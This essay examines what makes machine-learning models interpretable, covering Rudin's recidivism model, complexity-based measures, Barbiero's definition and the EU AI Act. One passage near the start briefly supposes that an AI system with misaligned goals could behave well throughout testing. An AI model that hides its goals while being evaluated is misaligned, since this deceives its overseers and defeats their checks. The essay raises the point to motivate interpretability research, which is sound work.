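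Such cases are still a small part of the field. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which rewording the instructions to a language model, or training it further, often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. This supports Krishnan's point that other methods may serve the same purpose.

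Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has no full substitute for one important aim, which is finding out whether an AI system's goals match human goals. That requires knowing what the system optimises for, and they argue that tests of its behaviour can't fully establish this. They don't prove it, but the argument is plausible, because a system with the wrong goals might behave well throughout testing. Krishnan's advice to consider the aim first would then lead back to interpretability.

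Their standard applies to research, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a definition of interpretability. Orgad and colleagues defend exploratory research because people can discover something true about how a model works before anyone knows how to use the finding.

### Constraining the model itself

Rudin agrees that interpretability depends on the field and that no single definition fits every use, but she wants developers to restrict the form of the model itself. For example, they might allow only a few terms or ensure that the prediction never falls as a certain input rises. Whether a model satisfies such a restriction is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the reader, although limits on what people can understand help determine which restrictions are worth having.

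One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use and that requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences. The short model has this advantage whether or not anyone reads it.

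Anyone who reads the three rules can also see what they leave out. Judges who use COMPAS have to allow for the seriousness of the current crime themselves, because COMPAS doesn't consider it, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Rudin's account of COMPAS also shows a danger in studying an imitation of a model instead of the model itself. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the system depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Whether the journalists' method was adequate depends on the aim. People can compare a system's outputs to find out whether it treats groups unequally, but they need to know its inputs to find out whether it uses race, because even a good imitation may use different inputs.

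Readability can also help before anyone has a specific decision in mind. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Strictly requiring the team to name a decision first could have discouraged that work, although finding out what was wrong with the data might itself count as a purpose.

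These examples mostly involve tables of meaningful facts, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her claim that accuracy need not suffer relies heavily on her own projects.

### Measures without a reader

If interpretability belongs to the model, we should be able to measure it without referring to a reader. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes "decision complexity", which counts nodes in a tree, features in a linear model and connections in a network. A full tree of depth 10 scores 2,047 and a network with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units scores 55, even though a person can follow one case through the tree far more quickly. The count also stays the same if someone replaces every named feature with an unnamed combination of features. It is a consistent measure of size, which is only part of what makes a model readable.

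Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, proposes measuring a model's "epistemic complexity" by how concisely someone could state all the assumptions needed to reproduce its results. He requires the statement to include a set of measurable quantities on which everything else rests, which prevents anyone from shortening it just by inventing a word. For example, someone could define "flurisk" as the output of an enormous network and then describe the model as "phone people with high flurisk". But no instrument measures flurisk directly, so the statement would have to include its definition, which would make it long again. Scorzato argues that this leaves a minimum length that nobody can reduce by changing the language or being cleverer.

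By this measure, logistic regression is fairly simple, because its features define it and a standard rule determines the weights from the data. A deep network is very complex. Nobody knows which details of its training affect its predictions, so a full statement of the model has to include either its parameters or both its starting values and its training data. Scorzato argues that people can't properly assess a model's reliability if they can't list what it assumes. He doesn't conclude that they should reject deep networks, since often no simpler model does the same job.

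The minimum complexity is the same for the doctor and the patient, but the model is harder for the patient to understand. Albumin is measurable, so including it in the score adds little complexity by this standard, even though the patient doesn't know what it means. Scorzato's measure can show that a model is too complex for anyone to grasp fully, but not that a particular person will understand a simple one. The measure doesn't depend on the reader, but it still depends on a purpose, because Scorzato chose it to assess reliability and therefore considers whole models rather than single decisions.

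*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. Suppose a linear model has four yes-or-no features, A, B, C and D, worth 5, 4, 2 and 1 points, and flags any patient who scores at least 6. A patient with only A and B scores 9, so the model flags them.

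- The smallest change that reverses the decision is to remove one feature, either A or B, which leaves 4 or 5 points.
- The smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision is A and B, because A alone gives only 5.
- If the clinic knows only that a patient has A, there are eight possible combinations of the other three features, and seven of them lead to a flag.

A computer can quickly answer the first two questions for any linear model by sorting the weights. Counting combinations is harder, because 60 unknown features have more than a billion billion combinations and no known shortcut works for every set of weights. But in a decision tree, a computer can count the combinations that reach each leaf and add up the counts.

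In the table, "easy" means that some method takes time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method exists if standard conjectures in computer science are true. The results for trees cover a slightly broader class of diagrams.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
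| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many ways of filling in missing facts give a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Neural networks never do better than trees or linear models, which gives some mathematical support to the common belief that they are less interpretable. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder to answer for deeper networks than for shallow ones. Whether trees or linear models do better depends on the question, so even when no human reader is involved, people have to specify what they want to know before they can rank the two.

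The patient and the auditor also ask questions of different scope. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds that explaining one decision and explaining the whole model often take different amounts of computation. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that collections of trees are generally easier to explain than collections of linear models. If the number of trees is fixed, a computer can answer four of the five kinds of question the paper studied in a time that grows moderately with the size of the trees.

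These theorems concern worst-case computational difficulty, not what a person finds clear. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) states that the theory of which models permit efficient explanations is still incomplete.

### Matching inferences

A definition can also mention the model and the reader together. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues call a model m interpretable for a user if, for every input x,

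τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here h is the user's way of drawing conclusions, and τ translates the model's variables into the user's terms. For the clinic's score, one route is to give the model (7, 1, 1, 0) and translate its decision as "phone". The other is to translate the numbers as "a vaccinated 70-year-old smoker with normal albumin" and let the doctor work out the decision. The score is interpretable for the doctor if both routes always give the same answer, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some inputs.

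The translation must preserve meaning. In the paper's example, "red" can become *rubrum* in Latin but not *unum*, which means "one". Any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so the definition is informative only when it specifies the user.

Checking every input is usually impossible, since even 100 black or white pixels can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different images. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose checking a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the task. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

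This definition treats readability as a relation between a model and a person, and makes it precise enough to test. But it leaves open what the person is trying to infer. An unvaccinated smoker of 70 with normal albumin scores 17, so the clinic doesn't phone. A doctor who follows the formula will reach the same decision, while one who uses medical knowledge may want to phone anyway. Both doctors understand the score equally well, but it matches only the first doctor's inferences. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to specify a purpose by saying whether h predicts the model or judges the patient.

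Matching answers don't guarantee matching steps. The answers may be enough for the patient, but an engineer who has to repair the program needs the steps to match too.

### Salt and water

Zhou and Danks conclude that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of a system. A natural reply is that a property can belong to a thing even if it also depends on something else. Salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, so its solubility depends on the liquid. But salt is soluble in water even when dry, because of its chemical structure. Similarly, the flu score can be readable by anyone who knows what albumin is, even if nobody uses it.

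The reply works well against the argument from different readers. Solubility is a property of salt even though salt doesn't dissolve in oil, and readability can likewise be a property of the score even though a patient can't read it. The patient's case does show that the description is incomplete until someone names the reader. People who call salt "soluble" without naming a liquid normally mean that it dissolves in water. A model has no equally obvious default reader, so calling it "interpretable" without naming one causes more confusion than calling salt "soluble".

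A description of a model can also include purposes. "A nurse can calculate this score in a minute" and "a computer can quickly find the smallest change that reverses this decision" are both claims about a model, and whether they are true doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A purpose determines only which of these claims matters.

The comparison with solubility fails for interpretation, which is an event, like dissolving. Solubility corresponds at most to interpret*ability*. Interpretation also needs information that neither the model nor the reader's ability to follow it provides. A doctor who discovers that the clinic's records lack a column for immune deficiency now has a likely explanation for the puzzling 4 points for vaccination, even though the formula is the same and no easier to calculate.

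People do the interpreting, but the model determines whether their statement of its pattern is faithful. Someone who says that the flu score subtracts points for vaccination is wrong, whatever their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. That may be too optimistic for some networks, but statements about those networks can still be right or wrong.

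Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The duty concerns how providers build their systems, but whether they have met it depends on what deployers can do with the system. The Act was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
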